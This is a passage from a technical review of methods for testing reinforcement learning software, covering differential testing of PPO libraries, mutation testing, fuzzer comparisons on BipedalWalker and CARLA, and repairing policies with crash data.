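A tester can also train policies with several implementations of the same algorithm and compare the results. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues did this with PPO from five popular libraries in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025). They used the same settings in each library and trained five policies per library on each of 56 Atari games, for a total of 1,400 training runs. The experiments took about 10,000 GPU hours.

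On a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional human tester scores 1, about half of the runs in Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL and Baselines scored above 1. In RLlib and Tianshou, fewer than 15 percent did.

The three better libraries also differed significantly from one another in nine games. With 56 tests at a five percent significance level, about three such differences should appear by chance, so some of the nine may not be real. The largest differences are clearly real, such as in Atlantis, where Baselines averaged about 2.1 million points and the other two averaged around 900,000.

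The cause in Atlantis was another time limit. Baselines let episodes run longer than the 108,000 frames that the other libraries allowed. With the same limit, Baselines' average score dropped to about 850,000, and the significant differences disappeared in Atlantis and two other games. The researchers also found two discrepancies in how the libraries limit and average their updates, but these didn't explain the gaps. After Hundal and colleagues reported the remaining six games, developers found two more discrepancies, one in how time limits were handled.

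Some performance gaps come from outside the algorithm's code. Tianshou's developers traced theirs to a misleading example in their repository. This reflects better on the library, but a researcher who copied the example would still have published a weak PPO baseline.

Hundal and colleagues found 23 papers that treat implementations as interchangeable, for example by using one library for part of an experiment and another for the rest. To see whether this matters, they used a different implementation to repeat three experiments from a 2017 study by Islam and colleagues on the best settings for the algorithm DDPG.

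| Setting | Original finding | With the other implementation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network size | the largest of three was best | the largest tied with a smaller one |
| Reward scale | no scaling was best | no clear winner |
| Batch size | 128 was best | 128 was best |

Two of the three conclusions changed. The new implementation could plausibly explain this, but so could chance, because each setting had only five runs and the researchers compared them with the published results instead of rerunning the original code. Either way, a reader who followed the 2017 advice might not get the promised improvement.

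Differential testing also doesn't show which implementation is wrong. Even if three libraries agree, they may have copied the same mistake.

### Giving the trainer a task with a known answer

A tester who has only one implementation can instead train it on a task designed so that the right behavior is known. *Fuzzy Logic Guided Reward Function Variation* (Zhang, Song et al., 2024) does this by inventing rewards. A correct trainer should learn whatever behavior the reward favors, even if that behavior is useless. If the delivery robot were rewarded for turning on the landing, a correct trainer would make it turn there more often as training continued, and so fall more often.

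Their oracle works as follows:

1. It generates ten random "intended policies", each of which assigns an action to a few reference states.
2. For each one, it builds a reward that rises as the state gets closer to a reference state and the action gets closer to the intended one. Fuzzy logic, which lets a statement be partly true, turns each kind of closeness into a number between 0 and 1, and the oracle multiplies the two. A state that matches to 0.8 and an action that matches to 0.5 give 0.4.
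3. It trains with that reward and tracks how closely the policy complies with the intended one.
4. The trial fails if compliance falls over the course of training, or if it settles and then drops sharply for five rounds in a row.
5. If fewer than 70 percent of the trials pass, the oracle labels the program buggy.

Zhang and colleagues injected bugs into Stable-Baselines3 to make 56 faulty versions. According to the paper's tables, the oracle caught 19 of them, while a team of five people who watched animations and learning curves caught 31. On the Frozen Lake task, the people caught 23 of 36 and the oracle caught nine. On Mountain Car, the oracle caught ten of 20 and the people caught eight. The researchers take this as a sign that the oracle suits complex tasks, but a difference of two programs is too small to show that, and Mountain Car isn't complex. The oracle can also miss faults by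 design, because a faulty trainer that learns slowly still shows rising compliance.

The group's 2025 paper uses tasks from control theory, where the tester can calculate a correct controller. The state X is a list of numbers, the action U pushes it around, and the goal is to bring X to zero:

X(t + 1) = A X(t) + B U(t).

For a stable system with controller U = −KX, theory provides an energy function, V(X) = XᵀPX, that falls at every step, like the height of a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. The matrix P solves the Lyapunov equation

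ÃᵀPÃ − P + Q = 0, with Ã = A − BK,

where Q is a matrix that the tester chooses.

We can check this by hand with a single variable. Let A = 1.2, B = 1, K = 0.7 and Q = 1. Then Ã = 0.5 and P = 4/3. From X = 2, the controller moves the state to 1, and the energy drops from 5.33 to 1.33. If the controller does nothing, the state grows to 2.4 and the energy rises to 7.68.

The oracle creates 20 random systems of this kind, each with two state variables, and rewards the program under test for low energy. It starts each learned controller from 800 random states and checks whether the energy falls in one step. One threshold sets the share of states from which the energy must fall for a controller to pass, and another sets the share of controllers that must pass.

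Zhang and colleagues tested it on 56 faulty and 56 correct versions of three algorithms. The table shows three settings and the verdicts of three human judges.

| Oracle | Faulty programs caught | Correct programs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy must fall in all states, for 75% of controllers | 45 | 15 |
| In 97.5% of states, for 75% of controllers | 36 | 2 |
| In 95% of states, for 75% of controllers | 34 | 0 |
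| Human judges | 38 | 38 |

The strictest setting caught the most bugs, but it flagged every version of the TD3 algorithm, faulty or correct, so it was useless for TD3. The human judges flagged as many correct programs as faulty ones, which is no better than guessing. They saw only recordings from two small tasks, and one abnormal recording was enough to flag a program.

The low false-alarm counts are weaker evidence than they seem. The 56 correct programs are copies of three programs with harmless instructions added, so the experiment measured false alarms on only three algorithms. The researchers also compared 15 pairs of thresholds on the same programs they used to report the results. Computing time was modest, at most 129 hours on a laptop for all 112 programs.

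### Checking single updates against a specification

Both oracles evaluate a program by the policies it trains, so they can't locate a bug. *Formal Specification and Testing for Reinforcement Learning* (Varshosaz, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2023) gives mathematical specifications for RL problems and for temporal-difference methods, which learn from targets like the one in the time-limit example. It also presents an interpreter that runs a specification, so that a tester can compare a real implementation with the specification.

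The tests are property-based, meaning they check general rules on many generated inputs instead of a few examples with known answers. One rule could be that the target must include the value of the next state unless the episode has really ended. A test of this rule would expose the time-limit bug in one update, without a training run.

To evaluate the tests, Varshosaz and colleagues introduced bugs into the programs and counted how many of the faulty versions, called mutants, the tests detected. For three quarters of the agents, the tests detected 90 percent of the mutants. Generic tests, which apply to any problem written with their library, accounted for almost half. The method needs access to the source code, and a mistake in the specification would cause wrong verdicts.

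### Mutation testing

Counting detected mutants also measures the quality of a test suite more directly than coverage does. For ordinary software, a mutation tool creates a mutant by making a small change to the code, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and then runs the tests. The tests kill the mutant if any of them fails, but if they all pass, the suite has a gap.

In RL, the change usually goes into the training code or the environment, and the tester has to train new policies with it. Because correct policies also differ from one another, a single bad result doesn't prove that the tests detected the mutation. Tambon and colleagues examined this problem with their tool, RLMutation. It has 11 kinds of mutation, such as adding noise to the reward, omitting the discount factor or losing the last state of an episode. They trained 20 policies for each mutation and compared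 them with 20 normal ones, using three definitions of a kill:

- Average ratio: in at least 80 percent of pairs, the mutant earns less than 90 percent of the normal policy's reward.
- Reward test: a statistical test finds a clear difference between the two groups' rewards.
- Distance test: the mutants' rewards differ from the normal ones by more than the normal ones differ among themselves.

The table shows how many of 12 mutations each definition counted as killed when the researchers ran the policies in the original, unmodified task.

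| Task and algorithm | Average ratio | Reward test | Distance test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart Pole, PPO | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Cart Pole, A2C | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Lunar Lander, A2C | 6 | 7 | 9 |

The policies and the tests are the same in each row, so a kill rate means little unless the tester also gives the definition.

The researchers then varied the physics, for example the gravity in Lunar Lander, to create more test environments. Six of the mutations were so crude that every environment exposed them. Others were much harder to detect. With PPO, the reward test missed the loss of an episode's last state, a bug related to the time-limit bug, in all eight Lunar Lander environments. Fewer environments often exposed a combination of two mild mutations than exposed at least one of the two on its own.

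Thomas and colleagues built μPRL to make mutants more realistic. They derived 15 mutations from their catalogue of developers' faults and implemented eight, such as training for too few steps or changing the discount factor. Their tool trains ten normal policies and ten mutants in pairs with the same seeds, then compares how often the two policies in each pair fail the tests. If the normal policy fails two of 50 tests and the mutant fails ten, a difference this large would arise by chance about three percent of the time, so the tests kill the mutant. If the mutant fails seven, the figure is 16 percent and it survives. The tool discards mutants that even the original training episodes can't expose and those that fail almost everywhere.

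A useful set of mutants should separate good tests from poor ones, so the researchers compared 50 easy starting states with 100 that a failure predictor had picked as difficult. The table shows the average share of mutants that each set of states killed.

| Task and algorithm | Easy tests | Difficult tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cart Pole, DQN | 66% | 71% |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 8% | 73% |
| Parking, SAC | 20% | 95% |
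| Humanoid, SAC | 0% | 17% |
| Humanoid, TQC | 5% | 10% |

RLMutation's mutants didn't separate the easy tests from the difficult ones, because even the easy tests killed at least 83 percent of the mutants. μPRL's mutants separated them much better outside Cart Pole. But the comparison favors the difficult tests, since there were twice as many of them and the researchers trained a separate predictor for each mutant, which a tester who doesn't know what the bug is can't do. In Humanoid, even the difficult tests missed more than 80 percent of the mutants.

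Testing the finished policy can't detect some faults. Most of the policies that Gou and Lu trained with faulty data performed about as well as normal ones, so only a check of the training run itself could have exposed the fault.

The main obstacle is the computing time needed for retraining. Tambon and colleagues needed 1,360 mutant policies for two small tasks, before combining any mutations. Thomas and colleagues trained about 1,700. At an hour per policy, training 1,700 policies would take one machine about 71 days, and a change to the algorithm would mean starting again.

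## Fuzzers compared under equal budgets, and uses of the failures they find

Most of the fuzzing results described earlier come from the tools' inventors, who chose the policies, time limits and baselines themselves. Such results can contradict one another. In BipedalWalker, CureFuzz found five times as many crashes as MDPFuzz, according to He and colleagues. When Kang and colleagues ran both tools on one policy for the same length of time, MDPFuzz found 12 times as many as CureFuzz.

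### Twelve hours on the same hardware

Their study compares random testing with five fuzzers: MDPFuzz; CureFuzz; SeqDivFuzz, which stops familiar runs early; Li and colleagues' diffusion method; and quality-diversity search, which looks for failures that differ in behavior. Every method had 12 hours on each of three tasks, with five repetitions. In 1,000 random tests, the policies failed 1.1 percent of the time in Mountain Car, 1.6 percent in BipedalWalker and 7.2 percent in CARLA. The researchers chose fairly reliable policies because any method can find crashes in a policy that fails constantly. They counted a crash only if their validation policy passed the same test.

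The table gives the average number of crashes and, in brackets, the share of tests that crashed.

| Method | Mountain Car | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 (1.31%) | 11,945 (3.32%) | 291 (15.2%) |
| Random testing | 5,731 (0.91%) | 8,026 (1.81%) | 157 (6.6%) |
| Quality-diversity search | 5,455 (1.20%) | 7,330 (5.56%) | 195 (9.0%) |
| Diffusion method | 1,210 (0.49%) | 1,050 (1.04%) | 188 (7.9%) |
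| CureFuzz | 1,045 (1.21%) | 1,000 (1.14%) | 140 (6.3%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (1.21%) | 97 (1.32%) | 77 (3.8%) |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes in every task, but its lead is clear only in BipedalWalker. In Mountain Car it beat random testing by two percent, less than the usual variation between repetitions. In CARLA, the standard deviation of the crash count was 55 percent of the average for MDPFuzz and 68 percent for quality-diversity search. With five repetitions, differences between methods that vary this much could easily be due to chance. The diffusion method's lead over random testing in CARLA is much smaller than MDPFuzz's, but it is more likely to be real because the method's results varied by only nine percent. Kang and colleagues report that MDPFuzz's advantage is statistically significant, but they give each method a single grade for all three tasks.

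Random testing beat four of the five fuzzers in Mountain Car and BipedalWalker. Kang and colleagues recommend that every study include random testing as a baseline, which many earlier studies did not.

The validation check discards real faults whenever the validation policy also fails, but in CARLA it probably discarded few of the crashes found by random testing. Random testing produced crashes that passed the check in 6.6 percent of runs, compared with a raw failure rate of 7.2 percent. The raw rate comes from only 1,000 runs, though, and the check may discard more of the harder scenes that fuzzers look for.

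### Equal time and equal tests

The ranking changes if the budget is a number of tests instead of a number of hours. In BipedalWalker, quality-diversity search needed 18 tests per crash, MDPFuzz 30 and random testing 55. MDPFuzz still found more crashes in 12 hours because it ran 359,301 tests, while quality-diversity search ran 131,919. Mazouni and colleagues gave every method 5,000 tests in their 2024 comparison, and quality-diversity search also beat MDPFuzz in BipedalWalker there.

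The fairer budget depends on the simulator. In BipedalWalker, quality-diversity search took 0.33 seconds per test and MDPFuzz took 0.12. If each test had taken 0.2 seconds longer to simulate and the crash ratios had stayed the same, quality-diversity search would have found slightly more crashes in the same 12 hours. In CARLA, where a random test takes about 18 seconds, the fuzzer's own calculations hardly matter. MDPFuzz had the higher crash ratio there, but both methods' results varied too much to show which was better.

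CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz didn't use their full 12 hours, because they discard seed inputs aggressively and ran out within four hours in Mountain Car and eight in BipedalWalker. CureFuzz began with 1,000 seed inputs and found exactly 1,000 crashes in BipedalWalker in all five repetitions, which suggests that it drops a seed input after one crash. A tester could restart it with fresh seed inputs, so the comparison probably understates what it can find in 12 hours. SeqDivFuzz stops runs early to save time, but this saves little in BipedalWalker, where a full run takes a tenth of a second. It completed only 7,413 tests there, compared with 444,764 for random testing. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the time it spends measuring coverage.

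The study also measures how early each method finds crashes, using the area under the curve of crashes found over time. A method that finds 100 crashes at a steady rate over 12 hours scores 100 × 12 / 2 = 600, and one that finds most of them in the first few hours scores higher. In BipedalWalker, MDPFuzz scored 77,815, quality-diversity search 54,275 and random testing 48,439. Quality-diversity search scored higher than random testing even though it had found fewer crashes by the end.

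The measure seems unfair to fuzzers that stopped early, because the calculation apparently ends when the fuzzer stops. CureFuzz found its 1,045 crashes in Mountain Car within four hours. If the curve had stayed at that level for the other eight hours, those hours alone would have added about 8,400 to the score, but the paper reports a score of only 943.

A final measure counts the mutations behind each crash. In Mountain Car, it is about one for MDPFuzz and nearly 1,000 for the diffusion method. MDPFuzz ran 76 tests per crash there, so the figure of one can't be the amount of testing needed to find each crash. It may be the number of mutations between a crash and its original seed input.

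### Which version of MDPFuzz won?

Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues replicated MDPFuzz and concluded that its density model, which measures how familiar a run is, was unnecessary. Kang and colleagues cite this result as their reason for using the "updated version" of MDPFuzz, but they don't say whether the density model was on. The version name doesn't show this either, because the replication's package can run with or without the model, according to its PyPI page, *Replicate of MDPFuzz*.

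The speed of the tests in Kang and colleagues' experiment suggests that the model was turned off. In the replication, the model more than doubled MDPFuzz's running time in every task except CARLA, so in BipedalWalker MDPFuzz should complete fewer than half as many tests with it as without it. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, MDPFuzz completed 81 percent as many BipedalWalker tests as random testing, which spends no time on guidance. They also describe MDPFuzz's guidance as lightweight and driven by sensitivity. This is good evidence but not proof, since a faster implementation of the model could also explain the speed.

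If the model was off, the winner was the simpler fuzzer from the replication, and the two studies agree. If it was on, they still don't conflict, because Kang and colleagues ran only one version and so didn't test whether the model helps. Both studies found that this kind of fuzzer beats random testing in BipedalWalker and CARLA.

### Many crashes, few kinds

Kang and colleagues count two crashes as different if either the starting state or the trajectory differs. Starting states in these tasks are lists of decimal numbers, so two crashes are almost never identical. If a walking robot falls in the same way from two starting states a millimeter apart, the falls count as two different crashes.

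To measure variety, the researchers compressed the crash data and grouped similar crashes into clusters, once by starting conditions and once by the behavior that followed. The table shows the average number of clusters.

| Method | BipedalWalker, starts | BipedalWalker, behavior | CARLA, starts | CARLA, behavior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Random testing | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
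| Quality-diversity search | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Diffusion method | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |

MDPFuzz's 291 crashes in CARLA show only two kinds of behavior, while the diffusion method's 188 show about ten. Kang and colleagues suspect that MDPFuzz can get stuck in one weak region. This would also explain why its CARLA results varied so much, since a run that hit a weak region early would produce many similar crashes.

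Kang and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that SeqDivFuzz, which has a reputation for varied crashes, excels at uncovering diverse crash behavior. The diversity score that ranks it first in BipedalWalker, 8.0, is for starting conditions, but the paper's text presents it as the score for behavior, which is actually 2.0. In the statistical comparison over all three tasks, SeqDivFuzz falls into the lower group for variety of behavior, and random testing is in the top group with quality-diversity search and the diffusion method.

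The scores are coarse. The method for choosing the number of clusters only compares groupings with two or more clusters, so 2 is probably the lowest possible score. Of the 36 averages the paper reports, 20 are exactly 2.0, including every behavior score in Mountain Car. A score of 2.0 could therefore mean either that the crashes are of two clearly different kinds or that they are all alike.

The clusters seem to reflect different kinds of failure, at least in BipedalWalker. The researchers examined four crashes from two clusters. In one cluster the robot lost its footing while moving slowly and fell forward, and in the other it tipped back, failed to recover and fell backward. An engineer would probably want to know about both, but four examples are too few to show that the clusters usually match different causes.

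The researchers also found almost no overlap between the starting states from which different fuzzers caused crashes. They infer that the fuzzers explore different regions and that testers should combine them. The advice may be sound, but the lack of overlap is weak evidence for it, because two fuzzers that explore the same small region of a space with 15 continuous variables will almost never pick exactly the same point. A better test would cluster the crashes from all the methods and count the clusters that only one method reached.

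### Retraining on the crashes

Kang and colleagues then used the crashes to repair the BipedalWalker policy. They left out CARLA because training there would have taken more than a month. For each method, they split the crashing runs into single steps and mixed 10,000 of these with 90,000 steps from the policy's original training. Each crash step was ten times as likely as a normal one to enter a training batch, so about 53 percent of the sampled data came from crashes. After 50,000 updates, they ran the same fuzzer on the repaired policy for another 12 hours. They also repeated the original 1,000 random tests, 16 of which the policy had failed before the repair.

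| Source of the crashes | Crashes before repair | Crashes after repair | Change | Failures in 1,000 random tests | Of these, new failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality-diversity search | 2,418 | 1,414 | −41.5% | 19 | 15 |
| MDPFuzz | 8,952 | 7,203 | −19.5% | 13 | 9 |
| Diffusion method | 773 | 664 | −14.1% | 13 | 11 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 85 | 75 | −11.8% | 16 | 14 |
| Random testing | 4,399 | 4,044 | −8.1% | 26 | 20 |
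| CureFuzz | 804 | 804 | 0% | 17 | 13 |

The last two columns show that retraining mostly replaced old failures with new ones. After retraining with crashes from quality-diversity search, the policy passed 12 of the 16 tests it had failed before but failed 15 that it had passed. The experiment has no control, such as a policy retrained on normal steps alone, so we can't tell how many of these changes came from the crash data rather than from further training in general.

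The reported improvement of 41.5 percent is also questionable. The unrepaired policy had 7,330 crashes in the first 12-hour experiment with quality-diversity search, but the repair experiment starts from 2,418. The paper doesn't explain this difference, which is almost five times as large as the improvement from repair.

A repaired policy may also have learned to withstand only the fuzzer used to repair it. Pang and colleagues judged their repair of the aircraft networks by running MDPFuzz again, which can't reveal this problem. Kang and colleagues tested each repaired policy with all six methods, and crashes increased in 12 of the 30 combinations where the repair and the test used different methods. The repair with CureFuzz's crashes did the most harm, and random testing then found 47.8 percent more crashes than before. After the repair with crashes from quality-diversity search, random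 testing found 15 percent more.

Quality-diversity search found fewer crashes after almost any repair. Four of the five repairs that used other methods' crashes cut its count by more than 41.5 percent, and the repair that used SeqDivFuzz's crashes cut it by 79.5 percent. The large gain may therefore be due more to how quality-diversity search behaves as a test than to the value of its crashes as training data.

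Only retraining on SeqDivFuzz's crashes lowered all six counts, by between 2.0 and 79.5 percent. Kang and colleagues credit the variety of these crashes, but in BipedalWalker only the starting conditions varied. The paper does not report how much the results vary across repeated retraining, so this success could be partly luck.

The two checks on overall safety also sometimes disagree. After the policy was repaired using crashes found by the diffusion method, it failed three fewer of the 1,000 random tests, but 12 hours of random testing found 28 percent more crashes. The longer test is more reliable because it includes hundreds of thousands of runs.

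One likely reason for these mixed results is that a crash shows which action the policy should have avoided, but not which one it should have taken. This is enough for the delivery robot, because if turning on the side path leads to a fall, the only other action is to go forward. A walking robot can set each of its motors to any value in a range, so ruling out one combination leaves infinitely many others. *FAR* (2026), a method for robots that retry a task after failing, points to a related danger. Failures often happen in situations that the training data do not cover, where a network that estimates the value of actions tends to rate them too highly. Retraining could then push the policy toward an untried action that the network has overrated.

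### Retraining on safe behavior near the failure

Tappler and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem in Super Mario Bros. and grid worlds by retraining the policy on examples of success. Their fuzz traces, the varied solutions that a genetic algorithm produces, contain many safe ways through each level. The repair works as follows:

1. It tests the policy at the boundary states and notes where the policy fails.
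2. It collects every step of the fuzz traces that lies close to one of these places. In Mario, "close" means within the horizontal distance that Mario covers during a test.
3. It runs the unrepaired policy to collect normal steps.
4. It retrains the policy on a mixture of both, raising the share of safe examples gradually from zero to one half so that the training data do not change abruptly. An extra term in the training loss makes the action in a safe example score higher than the alternatives.
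5. It lets the policy play 5,000 more episodes while it keeps learning from the safe examples.
6. It tests the policy again and, if failures remain, repeats the process with the new failing states added.

For the delivery robot, step 2 would find a trace that goes forward from the side path to the goal, which is what the robot has not learned to do.

The researchers compared repairing the policy with training it for another 15,000 episodes. In the game's third level, the extra training made the policy no safer. One round of repair brought the failure rate in the safety tests close to zero, but the policy still earned little reward because it now failed at a place that none of the tests covered. They added safe examples from around that place and ran a second round with stronger settings. The reward then rose, and the tests still found few failures.

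In the fourth level, the first repair made the policy less safe overall. It fixed most of the original failures but caused others elsewhere, much like the repairs in BipedalWalker. The second round fixed most of the new failures, and only one test still failed, in three of the five repetitions.

In a grid world with three rooms and lava, repair cut the share of failed tests to 0.6 percent, while extra training did not reduce it. The paper's text gives the original share as 16 percent, but the chart of the same results stops at three percent, so the original share may have been 1.6 percent. In that case, repair would have removed about 60 percent of the failures instead of 96 percent.

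These results are more encouraging than those from repairs with crash data, but the two studies used different tasks, learning algorithms and measures. The safety tests also start at the same boundary states used to select the training examples. They therefore show whether the repair worked in the situations it targeted, and the result on the third level suggests that the policy may still fail elsewhere. The method also needs a search that can find a safe way through, which is much harder on a public road than in a video game.

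Recent work on robots also uses failures to train the policy. In *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), a separate skill takes over where the policy got stuck and tries to complete the task, and the policy then learns from the corrected run. This teaches it what to do in positions its own mistakes lead to, which a demonstration from a clean start might never include. *RoboCoEvo* (2026) gets more training data from each failure by shifting the robot and the objects slightly in the simulator and running a recovery program from every variation. It draws half of the training data from the original demonstrations so that the policy doesn't forget what it could already do.

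*Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) repairs the policy together with its safety critic, a network that estimates how dangerous an action is. If it repaired only the policy, a critic that had underestimated a danger would continue to do so.

### Warning of a crash during a run

Kang and colleagues also used the crashes to train a monitor, a classifier that predicts during a run whether it will end in a crash. From each crashing run in BipedalWalker they took the last 25 steps before the crash, and from each successful run a random stretch of 25 steps. They trained a monitor on each method's crashes and tested it on the crashes from all six methods. Accuracy was between 93 and 100 percent in every combination. The monitors usually flagged less than one percent of normal runs by mistake, and never more than 5.2 percent.

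The high accuracy depends partly on the share of crashes in the data, which the researchers set at 30 percent of samples, while the real policy crashes in 1.6 percent of runs. Suppose a monitor catches every crash and wrongly flags 0.24 percent of normal stretches, a typical figure in the study. With one check per run, 1,000 runs would produce 16 correct warnings and about two false ones. But a monitor has to check throughout the run. A run of 300 steps contains 12 separate 25-step stretches, so if their errors are independent, about 28 of the 1,000 runs would trigger a false alarm. Most of the warnings would then be wrong, and an operator might start to ignore them.

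The timing of the warning matters even more. In the last 25 steps before a fall, the robot may already be tipping over. A monitor for the delivery robot that recognized the skid would predict every fall, but too late to prevent any, because the skid is a bad state. The experiment doesn't measure how early the monitors could give a warning. Ending the stretches 25 or 50 steps before the crash would test this, though the accuracy would probably be lower.

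A monitor trained on one fuzzer's crashes may work so well on another's because the final steps of most falls probably look similar, even though fuzzers can reach a fall from very different starting states.
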